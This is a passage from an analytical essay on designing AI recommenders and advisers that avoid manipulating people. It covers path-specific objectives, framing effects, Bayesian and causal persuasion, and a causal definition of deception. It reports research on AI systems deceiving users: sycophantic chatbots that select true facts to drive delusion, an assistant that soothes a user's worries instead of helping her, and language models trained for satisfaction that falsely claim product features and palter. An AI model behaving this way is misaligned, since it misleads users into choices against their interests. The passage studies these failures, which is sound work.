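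Carroll and colleagues admit that the two cases match partly because the model omits information. The cases could differ in a fuller model, though they doubt that anyone could include everything that matters. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposes adding meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone might enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and want to like them. Ashton and Franklin criticise several earlier remedies, including the path-specific objective, for ignoring these wishes: "Causal analysis alone won't cut it." If Diana wishes she enjoyed exercise, while Bob has no wish to believe in conspiracies, that is a reason to treat their cases differently.

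A designer could build this into the labels by opening only the preferences that a person wants to change and declaring the wish to change them delicate. The smoker's app would then get credit for weakening her craving but none for changing her mind about quitting. But it might still shame her into quitting. Ashton and Franklin recognise that people also have preferences about how their tastes change, so labelling the craving alone isn't enough.

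They also concede that a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and then change the ordinary preferences with the user's apparent approval. They say meta-preferences are usually more stable than ordinary ones, though an event such as a chronic illness can change them. But meta-preferences stay steady in daily life mostly because no one is trying hard to change them, so their stability is weak evidence that they would resist a system that gained by changing them.

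In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries turns out to be easier than continuing to encourage a better diet. She ends up eating badly and feeling content about it.

Kanwal and Tran would limit conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, which run from passing wants through practical goals and identity to values. They add up the conflict over time and set a ceiling:

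$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t,s_t)\le\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's layered preferences at time $t$, $s_t$ is her situation, including her beliefs, and $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how far the layers disagree about what to do. The factor $\gamma$ can give later conflict less weight, and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the most conflict the system may cause. The condition would stop an assistant from tempting Alice with burgers while she still cared about her health, but not from talking her out of caring, because that also ends the conflict. Kanwal and Tran intend wants and goals to give way to deeper commitments, but several of the measures they suggest for $D_{\text{coh}}$ are symmetric, so they give the same value whichever layer gives way. They add a condition that the person should endorse the outcome at the end, but Alice would satisfy it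 once she had been talked out of caring.

### Who should choose the labels

Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of delicate variables a complicated ethical decision and don't say who should make it. The designer is well placed to choose, because she draws the graph and knows what the system can measure, but she usually works for the company that profits from the influence. A savings firm choosing its own labels would have a commercial reason not to declare fear delicate. Carroll and colleagues expect such pressures to conflict often with users' well-being.

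Ashton and Franklin would give much of the decision to the user. Before showing an item, a recommender would tell her how it expected the item to change her preferences and ask whether she minded, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show her its guess about her tastes, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her correct it. The warnings would require good forecasts of how people will change, and users may tire of the questions. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. A recommender that words its own requests for consent could therefore manipulate the user through the wording.

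A regulator is less exposed to these pressures and can set rules that no firm may opt out of. Ashton and Franklin note that the EU's AI Act makes some algorithmic manipulation illegal. But a regulator can't know which smokers want help quitting or which clients would welcome some pressure to save.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) offers criteria for choosing the values that shape an AI model's behaviour, and they apply well to a list of delicate variables. The choice should be legitimate, meaning that the people it affects recognise and endorse the values behind it. It should also be open to inspection and robust enough that a well-resourced outsider can't easily sway it. A designer's private list is neither legitimate in this sense nor open to inspection, and the firm can influence consent that the adviser collects in the middle of a sale.

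Dividing the work would meet the criteria better. The regulator could fix a short list of variables, such as fear during a sale, that no firm may exploit for reward. Users could open particular preferences of their own to influence, away from any conversation with the adviser. The designer would publish the graph so that others could check the labels. Kanwal and Tran's model allows for this arrangement because it separates the actions a system learns to take from the way it presents options and asks for input, which designers and institutions control. The request for consent belongs in the second category, and someone who earns nothing from the answer should control it.

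## Dividing the person into reasoning and other parts

A rule that protects a client's fear during a sale works only if the designer can represent that fear separately from what the client knows about the plan. Farquhar and colleagues made a simple division of this kind by giving their simulated news readers both interests and loyalty. A finer version of the proposal would split the single node for the person into six: attention, evidence noticed, belief, feeling, deliberation and choice. The designer would then approve the path through belief and deliberation and disapprove the other paths.

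For the savings adviser, the approved path would be

what the adviser says → evidence noticed → belief → deliberation → choice → reward

and the most obvious unapproved path would be

what the adviser says → feeling → choice → reward

"Evidence noticed" means the facts the client takes in. The modeller could represent deliberation by, for example, the number of alternatives the client compares before choosing. Almost every message has to pass through attention, so the designer leaves the arrow from attention to evidence noticed open. But she can cut an arrow that runs directly from attention to choice, such as the one through which a flashing "Join now" button works.

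Deliberation is hard to represent in a causal graph because reasoning is largely a matter of how a person's choice responds to her beliefs, and a structural causal model represents that response with a function rather than a node. An adviser that wears a client down with jargon may weaken the effect of her beliefs on what she does without changing the beliefs themselves. The graph captures this only if the modeller adds a variable such as tiredness, with an arrow into deliberation.

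### The savings adviser in numbers

Suppose for simplicity that only two things about the client matter. Her understanding of the plan, $B$, is 1 if she understands it and 0 if not. Her alarm, $E$, is 1 if she is alarmed and 0 if she is calm. Stating the facts sets $B$ to 1, an alarming speech sets $E$ to 1, and silence leaves both at 0. The chance that she joins is

$$0.1+0.4B+0.3E+0.1BE.$$

The adviser's reward is 1 if she joins and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward equals this chance. The table compares this expected reward with the scores the adviser would get under different labels and baselines.

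| Adviser's action | Real chance of joining | Score with $E$ held at 0 | Score with $B$ held at 0 | Score with both held at 0 | Score with $E$ held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Facts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Alarm | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Facts and alarm | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An ordinary reward-maximising adviser states the facts and adds alarming speech, because that gives the highest real chance, 0.9. If the designer declares the client's alarm delicate, with silence as the default, stating the facts scores 0.5 with or without the alarming speech, so the adviser has no reason either to frighten the client or to avoid doing so.

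Small factors outside the score can break that tie. If the firm tries several versions of the adviser and keeps the one with the most sign-ups, it will favour a version that frightens people, since 0.9 is higher than 0.5. To avoid this, the firm would have to use the path-specific score to choose between versions as well. A small penalty for alarming the client would also break the tie, but it would discourage the adviser from giving honest news that worries the client.

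It is worse to declare understanding delicate instead. The facts then add nothing to the score, so alarm scores 0.4 with or without them. If both variables are delicate, every action scores 0.1, so none scores higher than silence.

The last term in the formula, $0.1BE$, depends on both paths. The facts alone raise the chance of joining by 0.4 and the alarm alone by 0.3, but together they raise it by 0.8. The extra 0.1 appears only when the client both understands the plan and is alarmed, so holding $E$ at 0 leaves it out of the score.

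But if a newspaper article has already frightened the client, the baseline for $E$ is 1. Silence then scores 0.4 and the facts score 0.9, so the facts add 0.5, compared with 0.4 for a calm client. An adviser with time for only one client would rather inform a frightened one than a calm one, although it has no incentive to frighten anybody. If fear instead made the facts harder to use, with an interaction of −0.1, the facts would add only 0.3 for the frightened client, and the adviser would prefer the calm one. Whatever baseline the designer chooses will assign the interaction to one path, to the other, or to neither.

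### What a valid split needs

To estimate the four real chances in the table, the firm needs to observe people with every combination of understanding and alarm. It might explain the plan to some clients on a quiet afternoon and to others just after they watch a worrying film. This works only if the film changes their alarm without teaching them anything about pensions.

The firm also has to measure the two parts separately. Suppose it measures understanding by asking, "Do you see why saving matters?" A frightened client may say yes without knowing what the plan costs. The firm would then record $B$ as 1, and the alarming speech would score 0.5, the score meant for the facts. A client would be less likely to pass a short quiz on the fees through fear alone.

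Each arrow must also carry only one kind of influence. Suppose a calm explanation makes the client understand 60 per cent of the time, and the same explanation in an urgent voice does so 80 per cent of the time. With $E$ held at 0, the calm explanation scores $0.1+0.4\times0.6=0.34$. If the urgent voice holds her attention directly, the urgent explanation scores 0.42 and the adviser learns to use it. If the voice works only by frightening her, the urgent explanation also scores 0.34, because the objective uses the attention she would pay if she were calm. The designer can't tell which score is right by counting how many clients understand.

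Farquhar and colleagues use a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that gives the condition under which experiments can't determine a path-specific effect. This happens when the action affects a variable from which both an approved path and an unapproved path lead to the outcome. In the divided client, the evidence she notices is such a variable. Reading that her pension will fall short can both change her beliefs and frighten her. Scoring only the approved path therefore raises the cross-world question of what she would do if her beliefs responded as though she had read the letter and her feelings as though she hadn't.

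A fixed baseline makes the problem easier. If the designer always holds alarm at "calm", she could in principle run an experiment to find out what informed clients do when something keeps them calm. She would still need a way to calm people that didn't affect their choices by some other route.

### Two kinds of thinking and two routes to persuasion

Two-process theories in psychology distinguish fast, automatic thinking, called Type 1, from slow, deliberate thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that many of the influences people suspect of being manipulative, including framing and the use of cognitive biases, are associated with Type 1 thinking. A designer might therefore use this division to approve influence through slow thinking and disapprove influence through fast thinking.

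But speed is a poor guide to whether someone is responding to evidence. An experienced accountant may see at a glance that a growth forecast is implausible, while a client who has decided out of fear to join may spend an evening constructing arguments for joining. Under the proposed labels, the accountant's judgement would count as disapproved and the client's arguments as approved.

The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed to explain persuasion, is closer to what the designer wants. It describes a central route, where people think about the merits of a message, and a peripheral route, where they rely on cues such as the speaker's attractiveness or apparent expertise. People tend to take the central route when they are motivated and able to think about the message. The savings adviser's statement of costs seems to belong on the central route, and its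 confident manner on the peripheral one.

The central route doesn't guarantee good reasoning, though. Petty and Cacioppo count a message as strong if people who have been told to think about it have mostly favourable thoughts. In *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages*, Bhui and Gershman object that this begs the question, because it describes what strong arguments do without explaining what makes them strong. The definition is still useful for finding out whether people are thinking about a message, because the difference between strong and weak messages should affect them more if they are. It is less useful for labelling paths, because a clever but misleading growth forecast may give attentive clients mostly favourable thoughts and so count as strong.

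Other critics doubt that there are two routes. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues argue that people use both cues and arguments as evidence. "She is an expert, so she is probably right" has a premise and a conclusion like any other argument. On this view, the routes differ mostly in how much work it takes to use the evidence, so the designer has little reason to approve one and not the other.

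### Feelings that carry information

Removing feeling from the approved path assumes that feeling adds nothing a person could reasonably use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of graphic warnings about smoking or about texting while driving, which don't seem obviously manipulative even if they contain no new facts. Appeals to the Golden Rule also ask people to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end of an action, and it is hard to believe that they are all manipulative.

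A savings client may know that her pension will be £90 a week without having grasped what living on that would be like. If the adviser accurately describes a winter on that income, she may learn from her alarm how much she cares about avoiding it. The adviser could produce the same alarm in a client with a generous pension by describing a winter she will never face. In the model, $E$ is 1 in both cases, and declaring $E$ delicate removes credit for both.

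A person's feelings can also be evidence about the adviser. A client may become uneasy because the adviser keeps changing the subject when she asks about fees, even if she can't say what bothers her. Under an ordinary reward for sign-ups, her unease gives the adviser some reason to answer. Declaring her feelings delicate removes that reason, just as declaring loyalty delicate removes a recommender's reason to avoid clickbait.

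The designer could try to separate justified from unjustified alarm. She would then need a variable for how well the client's alarm fits the client's circumstances, and the adviser's effect on that variable would depend as much on the client's pension as on the client's mind. That may be a better label than "feeling", but it no longer divides the person into reasoning and other parts.

### When a shortcut is good reasoning

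A person shopping for earbuds can't test every pair, so she may just pick one with a high star rating. This is a heuristic, a simple rule that saves effort, and the rating would count as a peripheral cue under the two-route model. Relying on ratings is also sensible if they usually reflect quality. Bhui and Gershman show that the sensible response to a rating depends on where the shopper believes ratings come from.

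In their model, genuine reviews give a product the rating it deserves, from one to five stars, and each level of quality is equally likely. Fake reviews give five stars 80 per cent of the time and four stars 20 per cent of the time, whatever the quality. If 10 per cent of products have fake reviews, a five-star rating has a 31 per cent chance of being fake, and a four-star rating has a 10 per cent chance. Five stars still indicate the better product, with an expected quality of about 4.4 against 3.9. But if half of products have fake reviews, the same calculation gives an expected quality of 3.4 for five stars and 3.5 for four, so a shopper who reasons correctly should prefer the lower rating.

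Bhui and Gershman tested this on 852 people, who said how reviews averaging three, four or five stars would affect their interest in a pair of earbuds. They answered again after imagining that the manufacturer also ran the website. Higher ratings then raised their interest less, and people whose interest fell most also tended to become more suspicious of the reviews. For 142 participants, or 16.7 per cent, a higher rating sometimes reduced interest. The model doesn't explain 27 of these participants, who liked four stars less than three but five more than four, and whose suspicions didn't follow the same pattern.

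The same researchers studied the car rental firm Avis's slogan, "We're No. 2—that means we try harder." Coming second sounds like a weakness, but a customer may think that the leader is popular only because it has more money for advertising. In Bhui and Gershman's model, a firm's quality $q$ depends on its resources $r$, and its popularity $p$ depends on both:

$$q=c\,r+\varepsilon_q,\qquad p=a\,q+b\,r+\varepsilon_p.$$

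The $\varepsilon$ terms are chance, each with a variance of 1. The letters $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the strengths of three arrows: from quality to popularity, from resources to popularity, and from resources to quality. If the slogan lowers the customer's estimate of the firm's popularity by $\Delta p$ and of its resources by $\Delta r$, her estimate of its quality changes by

$$\frac{(ab-c)\,\Delta r-a\,\Delta p}{a^2+1}.$$

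Suppose $a=1$, $c=0.5$ and both estimates fall by 1. If she thinks money buys a lot of popularity, so that $b=2$, the slogan raises her estimate of quality by 0.25. If $b=1$, it lowers her estimate by 0.25. She reasons correctly from her beliefs in both cases, even though the slogan has opposite effects.

To test this, researchers showed participants a version of the slogan from an invented rental company and analysed answers from 1,711 of them. Among those who had read that richer firms could advertise more, 65 per cent said the message made them more likely to choose the second-placed company, compared with 55 per cent of those who had read that both firms advertised about equally. A third group read that cars were expensive to maintain, which should make money matter more for quality. The figure for that group was 61 per cent, though the evidence for a real difference was weaker. Only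 11 per cent of those who read about equal advertising became less likely to choose the company, so the change in context weakened the message's effect without reversing it overall.

In the savings adviser example, the 0.4 attached to understanding is therefore an average, and the effect may be positive for some clients and negative for others. If low fees raise the chance of joining by 0.5 for five clients in six, and lower it by 0.1 for the sixth, who takes them as a sign of a careless firm, the average is still 0.4. To score a statement of fees for a particular client, the designer needs to know why she thinks the fees are low. An adviser that can learn this has an advantage over the designer, because it can choose which true statement to make to each client.

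### What a frame can reveal

People rate ground beef labelled "75 per cent lean" more highly than the same beef labelled "25 per cent fat". This is a framing effect, in which two descriptions of the same fact lead to different judgements. It looks like a clear case of influence that doesn't work through reasoning, because the two descriptions are equivalent. One explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations and "fat" unpleasant ones, which would put the frame on the unapproved path.

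However, the listener learns which description the speaker chose as well as the proportion of fat. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore argue that a framing effect is irrational only if the frames are also equivalent in information, meaning that the listener learns nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them. If speakers are more likely to call beef "lean" when it is leaner than usual, hearing that word is some evidence that it is.

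Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describe experiments in which speakers choose frames this way. In one, participants rolled a black-and-white die six times and then described the result. Some had a die with one black side and others a die with five, and the experimenters had secretly weighted some of the dice. When black came up three times, 83 per cent of participants whose die had one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36 per cent of those whose die had five. People tended to mention black when it came up more often than they would have expected.

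Listeners respond to this pattern. Participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one, then handed over either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup", as requested. Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to hand over the one that had started full. Follow-up questions suggested participants didn't realise the experiment was testing how they interpreted the words.

Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, went further and measured separately what readers infer from a frame. Some of their 414 students read that a basketball player had made 40 per cent of his shots, and others that he had missed 60 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first group rated his value at 4.93 and the second at 3.42. Two other groups read the same descriptions but, instead of rating the player, estimated the percentage of shots a typical player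 makes. Those who read "made" estimated 42 per cent, and those who read "missed" estimated 49 per cent.

The researchers then gave each of these estimates to a new participant, along with a description of the player that included both his made and his missed shots. The new participants rated him at 5.50 if their estimate came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". The inference alone was enough to produce a framing effect. This effect was about half the size of the original in standard units, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show how much the associations contribute, if at all.

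This procedure comes close to what a valid split needs, because it passes on a belief without the words that produced it. But the belief was a single number, and a client's understanding of a pension would be harder to transfer this way.

*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against treating framing as a failure of reflection. The sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math" literally expresses equality, but it uses boys as the standard of comparison, which suggests that boys are naturally better. In two experiments with 1,593 people, those who were better at picking up such implications were more likely to accept them. Scores on a test of reflective thinking, and people's reports of how much they enjoy thinking, didn't predict who would be affected. This is a correlation, and it concerns one kind of sentence, but a designer who labelled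 paths by how reflective they are would have misjudged this path. People reasonably inferred what the speaker meant, but that inference supported a stereotype that the accompanying report contradicted.

The case for information leakage is weaker when people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In one example, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that is certain to save 200 of them to a gamble on saving everyone, but they prefer the gamble when the same programmes are described by how many people will die. Sher and McKenzie say they don't know how much of this comes from leaked information. In a preliminary experiment, 81 per cent of people who preferred the certain option described it as saving lives, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. A description can therefore reveal the speaker's preference, but the experiment doesn't show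 that this is why listeners change their choices.

Frames can also be ambiguous. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (2021) examines a tendency to mention the part of a whole that is larger or has increased. An adviser who says that 80 per cent of savers reach their target may mean that this is unusually good, or may just be mentioning the larger group.

A frame is informative only if the speaker would have chosen differently if the facts had been different. Leong (2018) found that speakers chose informative frames when they were cooperating with the listener, but an adviser who is rewarded for sign-ups isn't in that position. Sher and McKenzie's participants were more likely to choose the "saved" description when told to persuade someone to take the certain option than when arguing for the gamble.

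Suppose ordinary speakers describe a savings plan by its success rate 80 per cent of the time when it is better than a typical plan and 40 per cent of the time when it isn't. If the client starts out thinking the two cases equally likely, hearing the success rate should raise her estimate of the probability that the plan is better than typical from 1/2 to 2/3. But if an adviser always quotes the success rate, its choice to do so is no evidence about the plan, and her estimate should stay at 1/2. If she takes the adviser for an ordinary speaker, she will still raise her estimate to 2/3. Her mistake runs through evidence noticed and belief, so the adviser gets credit under the objective for any sign-ups that result from it. The firm could require the adviser to give both the success and failure rates, though the adviser would still choose which to put first.

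## Informing, arguing and demonstrating along an approved path

Suppose the designer has managed to divide the client into reasoning and other parts, and cut every path through fear, mood and flashing buttons. The adviser then earns credit only for what the client concludes from evidence, but it can still inform her, argue with her and show her things.

### What the client can check

Informing gives the client a source's word. If the adviser tells her that the plan's fee is 0.4 per cent, the graph is

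the fee → what the adviser says → what the client believes

She hasn't seen the fee, so she can only check whether the adviser is in a position to know it and would have said something else if the fee had been higher.

Arguing gives her an inference. Suppose she already knows that two plans hold the same funds and that one charges 0.4 per cent and the other 1 per cent. The adviser points out that the cheaper plan should therefore leave her with more:

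what the client already knows → the conclusion she draws ← the adviser's argument

She can check that the conclusion follows even if she thinks the adviser is a crook. But she can't tell from the argument alone whether the adviser left something out, such as a penalty for leaving the cheaper plan early.

Demonstrating lets her observe the thing itself. The adviser might open a live account and let her withdraw £10 to see how fast the money arrives:

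how withdrawals work → what the client sees → what the client believes

Another arrow runs from the adviser's choice of account to what she sees. She can see for herself how fast this withdrawal is, but she has to assume that the account is typical.

The adviser's motive matters differently for informing, arguing and demonstrating. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, describe explaining away, in which learning of one cause of an event makes people put less weight on the others. The statement "the fee is low" has two possible causes, a low fee and an adviser that wants a signature. A client who learns that the adviser is rewarded for sign-ups should therefore treat the statement as weaker evidence about the fee. The motive doesn't make a valid argument less valid. In a demonstration, it affects which account the adviser opens,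 and the client can remove that influence by picking the account herself, which is an intervention in the causal sense.

A designer could use these differences to give more credit for demonstrations than for bare assertions. That would reduce the client's dependence on the adviser's word, but the adviser would still choose what to assert, argue and show.

### True facts chosen for their effect

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of selection. Its simulated user is unsure whether vaccines are safe. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, so only evidence changes her belief. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two relevant facts and reports one. Each fact has a 60 per cent chance of supporting vaccine safety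 if vaccines are safe, and a 40 per cent chance if they are dangerous.

An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic chatbot that may only report true facts picks whichever best supports what the user just said. Suppose vaccines are safe but the user has voiced a doubt. The impartial chatbot gives her a worrying fact 40 per cent of the time. The sycophantic one does so whenever at least one of the two facts is worrying, which is $1-0.6^2=64$ per cent of the time. If she thinks the sycophantic chatbot is impartial, she becomes more doubtful, voices doubts more often, and gets more worrying facts.

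Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who became 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the count, but it still rose with sycophancy, and the increase was significant even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. They then modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how much. She was less susceptible but not immune. The chatbot that selected true facts did her more damage than one that could invent them, probably because selection is harder to detect.

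These people are simulated, so we can't infer from the counts how often real users go wrong. But the counts show that the label would permit this influence, because the chatbot affects the user only through evidence and belief.

### The prosecutor and the judge

The wary user still has to guess what the chatbot is doing, whereas the listener in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) knows the speaker's strategy completely. In their example, a judge thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a defendant is guilty, and she convicts if she comes to think the chance is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which tests to run and whom to question, but he must by law report the full result.

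If he doesn't investigate, she always acquits. If he runs an investigation that settles the question, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. He can do better with one that always flags the guilty but also flags 3/7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. After a flag, the chance of guilt is

$$\Pr(\text{guilty}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.3\times 1}{0.3\times 1+0.7\times\frac{3}{7}}=\frac{0.3}{0.6}=0.5.$$

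This just reaches her threshold, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when she is indifferent, so she convicts all 60. If the investigation flagged any more innocent people, she would think a flagged defendant less than 50 per cent likely to be guilty and would convict nobody. If it flagged fewer, the prosecutor would get fewer convictions.

The judge reasons correctly. She ends up 50 per cent sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in 40, an average of 30 per cent, the same as her prior. No evidence can shift the average belief of someone who updates correctly, but the prosecutor can control how her beliefs spread around that average, and he puts as many cases as possible exactly at the threshold for conviction. With a prior $p$ and a higher threshold $t$, he can achieve a conviction rate of at most $p/t$. A judge with the same prior who required 90 per cent certainty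 would convict at most a third of defendants.

It is hard to call this manipulation if the judge's state of mind is what matters. The prosecutor tells no lies and hides no results, and the judge knows that he designed the investigation to maximise convictions, so this looks like a pure case of rational persuasion. The investigation also doesn't make her verdicts less accurate. Without it, she acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she rightly convicts 30 people and rightly acquits 40, so she is again right in 70.

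But that figure also supports the opposite view. The investigation changed 60 verdicts without making the judge any more accurate. A decisive investigation would have made her right every time, but the prosecutor passed it over because it would have convicted fewer people. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a sender who chooses information "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit", though economists may use "manipulating" more loosely than philosophers do.

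Whether what the prosecutor does counts as persuasion depends heavily on the judge knowing how the investigation was designed. A savings adviser could use a questionnaire in the same way, choosing questions whose results would lead some unsuitable clients to believe that the plan probably suits them. A client who knew how the adviser chose the questions would be in the judge's position. A client who took the questionnaire to be decisive would join whenever the result was favourable, so the adviser could design it to give everybody a favourable result. The adviser also has a duty to the client that the prosecutor may not have to the judge. The judge expects a prosecutor to seek convictions, whereas the client came for help in deciding well and bears the loss if the decision is wrong.

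### Withholding a fact that might mislead

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, the philosopher Hugh Breakey (2023) considers a speaker with better motives. Anna holds a strong pro-choice view on abortion and wants to persuade Bob of it. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him hesitate, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks he would be wrong to hesitate.

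Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it. The speaker wants to persuade a listener of a claim, and sincerely thinks the claim is true and justified. She knows a fact that he might consider important evidence against it, and she deliberately leaves that fact out so that it won't mislead him. He has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Anna gives Bob only sound reasons, but Breakey argues that she probably still wrongs him, because he would want to judge on all the evidence he considers relevant and hasn't agreed to let her filter it. Her method also fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", because it works only while Bob doesn't know about it.

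However, leaving things out is often fine. Nobody has time to say everything, and Breakey allows a speaker to concentrate on her strongest points or frame a case around them. Lack of time becomes a weaker excuse as the conversation gets longer, and burying an awkward fact in the fine print counts as suppressing it. It also matters whether the audience expects omissions. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them, and customers know that salespeople present one side.

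The savings adviser falls between these cases because it is presented as an honest helper but rewarded like a salesperson. It might leave out last year's losses because it expects the client to overreact. If she knows she is dealing with a salesperson, she can look up the losses herself, but if she thinks she is getting frank advice, she has no reason to look. The omission affects her decision through the same gap in her evidence in both cases, and a label on the path gives the adviser the same credit.

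An adviser trained on sign-ups may not meet Breakey's conditions, since it needn't have any view about whether the plan is good. That doesn't excuse it, because Breakey says arguments outside the definition can be just as wrong, and Anna was at least trying to lead Bob to the truth.

### Choosing which variables to disclose

A speaker can also choose which variables the listener thinks about. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) gives the example of a business school that wants an employee to believe an MBA raises earnings. In the example it doesn't. Able and sociable people tend to take the degree and also to earn more, and job experience separately raises earnings. The employee knows that people with MBAs tend to earn more, but she wonders whether high earners simply choose to study.

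The school tells her about job experience and lets her see the data. Across the whole population, experience and the degree are unrelated. Among people with the same earnings, though, knowing someone's experience helps to predict whether they have the degree. If earnings led people to take the degree, experience would be related to the degree across the whole population as well. Of all the causal graphs that contain only these three variables, just one fits:

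degree → earnings ← experience

The employee concludes that the degree raises earnings. All the data the school showed her is true, but the school left out ability and social skills.

Her employer, who would have to pay for the course, now wants to correct her. Telling her about ability isn't enough, because the degree and earnings remain related among people of equal ability. The employer has to tell her about social skills too. In general, to dispel a supposed link, the sender has to disclose enough variables to account for every common cause, and there may be many. Establishing a link can take just one extra variable, another cause of the outcome that is unrelated to the supposed cause. If the link is real but no such variable exists, the sender can instead disclose two independent variables that affect the outcome only through the supposed cause.

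If earnings really did lead people to take the degree, the sender could not convince this employee that the degree raises earnings with any choice of variables. A more naive employee accepts any causal story that fits the data, so the sender could convince her without extra variables.

The order of disclosure also matters. Suppose the employer first tells the employee about a scholarship lottery, which affects who takes the degree but not what they earn. She then concludes, again wrongly, that high earnings lead people to study. If the school later tells her about experience, no graph of the disclosed variables fits all the data, so the school has no explanation to offer her, and her first false belief protects her from a second.

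Burkovskaya and Starkov call this employee sophisticated, but she considers only graphs made of the variables she has heard about. A more suspicious person would allow for an unmentioned common cause, and the school's argument would fail. Unlike the judge, she makes a mistake, but it is a mistake in reasoning from evidence, and the designer has approved all influence that goes through such reasoning. A savings adviser could make the same kind of case that joining makes people richer, by mentioning inheritances and leaving out prudence. Under an objective that credits sign-ups, this short false account scores better than a true one that takes all afternoon.

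### Labelling the adviser's side

Since selection happens before the message reaches the client, the designer might label the arrows into the message as well:

the facts → what the adviser says ← what would move this client

She could approve the arrow from the facts to the message and cut the one from the client's likely reaction. To test the result, she could ask whether the message would have changed with different facts and the same client, and whether it would have changed with a different client and the same facts.

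| What the adviser says | Changes with the facts? | Changes with the client? |
|---|---|---|
| The full list of fees, read to everyone | Yes | No |
| The success rate, quoted to everyone | The figure does, but not the choice to quote it | No |
| An explanation of whatever this client has misunderstood | Yes | Yes |
| The true fact most likely to make this client sign | Yes | Yes |

The tests catch the adviser that always quotes the success rate, if the designer asks about the choice as well as the figure. They can't distinguish a good teacher from a manipulator who sticks to true facts, because both adapt what they say to the facts and to the listener. They differ in what they use their knowledge of the listener for. Cutting the arrow from the client would stop both of them from tailoring what they say, and an adviser could still learn in training what moves the average client and say that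 to everyone.

Measuring dependence on the truth is still useful for detecting cruder failures. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. The researchers tested small Llama language models as shopping assistants. A user wanted a particular feature, and the researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had it, lacked it, or might or might not have it. Training for immediate user satisfaction raised the rate at which the assistant claimed the product had the feature from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent when the product lacked it, and from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent when the assistant didn't know. The association between the facts and the claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

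Liang and colleagues also compare a model's claims with its own beliefs, which they estimate from the probabilities it gives to answers in a multiple-choice question. Their index is

$$\text{BI}=1-|r|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between how likely the model thinks a statement is and whether it asserts it. The index is near 1 if the claims have nothing to do with the beliefs. It is near 0 if they follow the beliefs closely, and also if the model reliably asserts the opposite of what it believes, so the sign of $r$ is needed to tell honesty from lying. An assistant that asserts only what it believes, but mentions only what sells, could also score near 0.

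The researchers therefore had another AI model look separately for paltering, which is using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Paltering became more common after the training and did more harm. A reply that paltered lowered the value users got from their choices by 0.49 on the researchers' scale before training and by 0.89 afterwards, when it did more harm than any of the other three kinds of misleading talk they measured, including unsupported claims. But people who rated the replies agreed with one another only slightly about which ones were misleading, so a designer who wanted to penalise paltering would have trouble getting consistent labels.

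### A causal definition of deception

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors proposed a causal definition of deception that doesn't require a false statement. As Sahbane and colleagues restate it, a speaker deceives a listener about a claim if the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision, the listener falsely believes the claim, and the speaker doesn't believe it.

The definition describes beliefs and intentions in terms of behaviour. Someone believes a claim if she acts as though she had observed it to be true and would have acted differently had she observed it to be false. Roughly, a speaker intends an outcome if the speaker would have been willing to choose another policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. This makes the definition usable for an AI system without settling whether the system has a mind.

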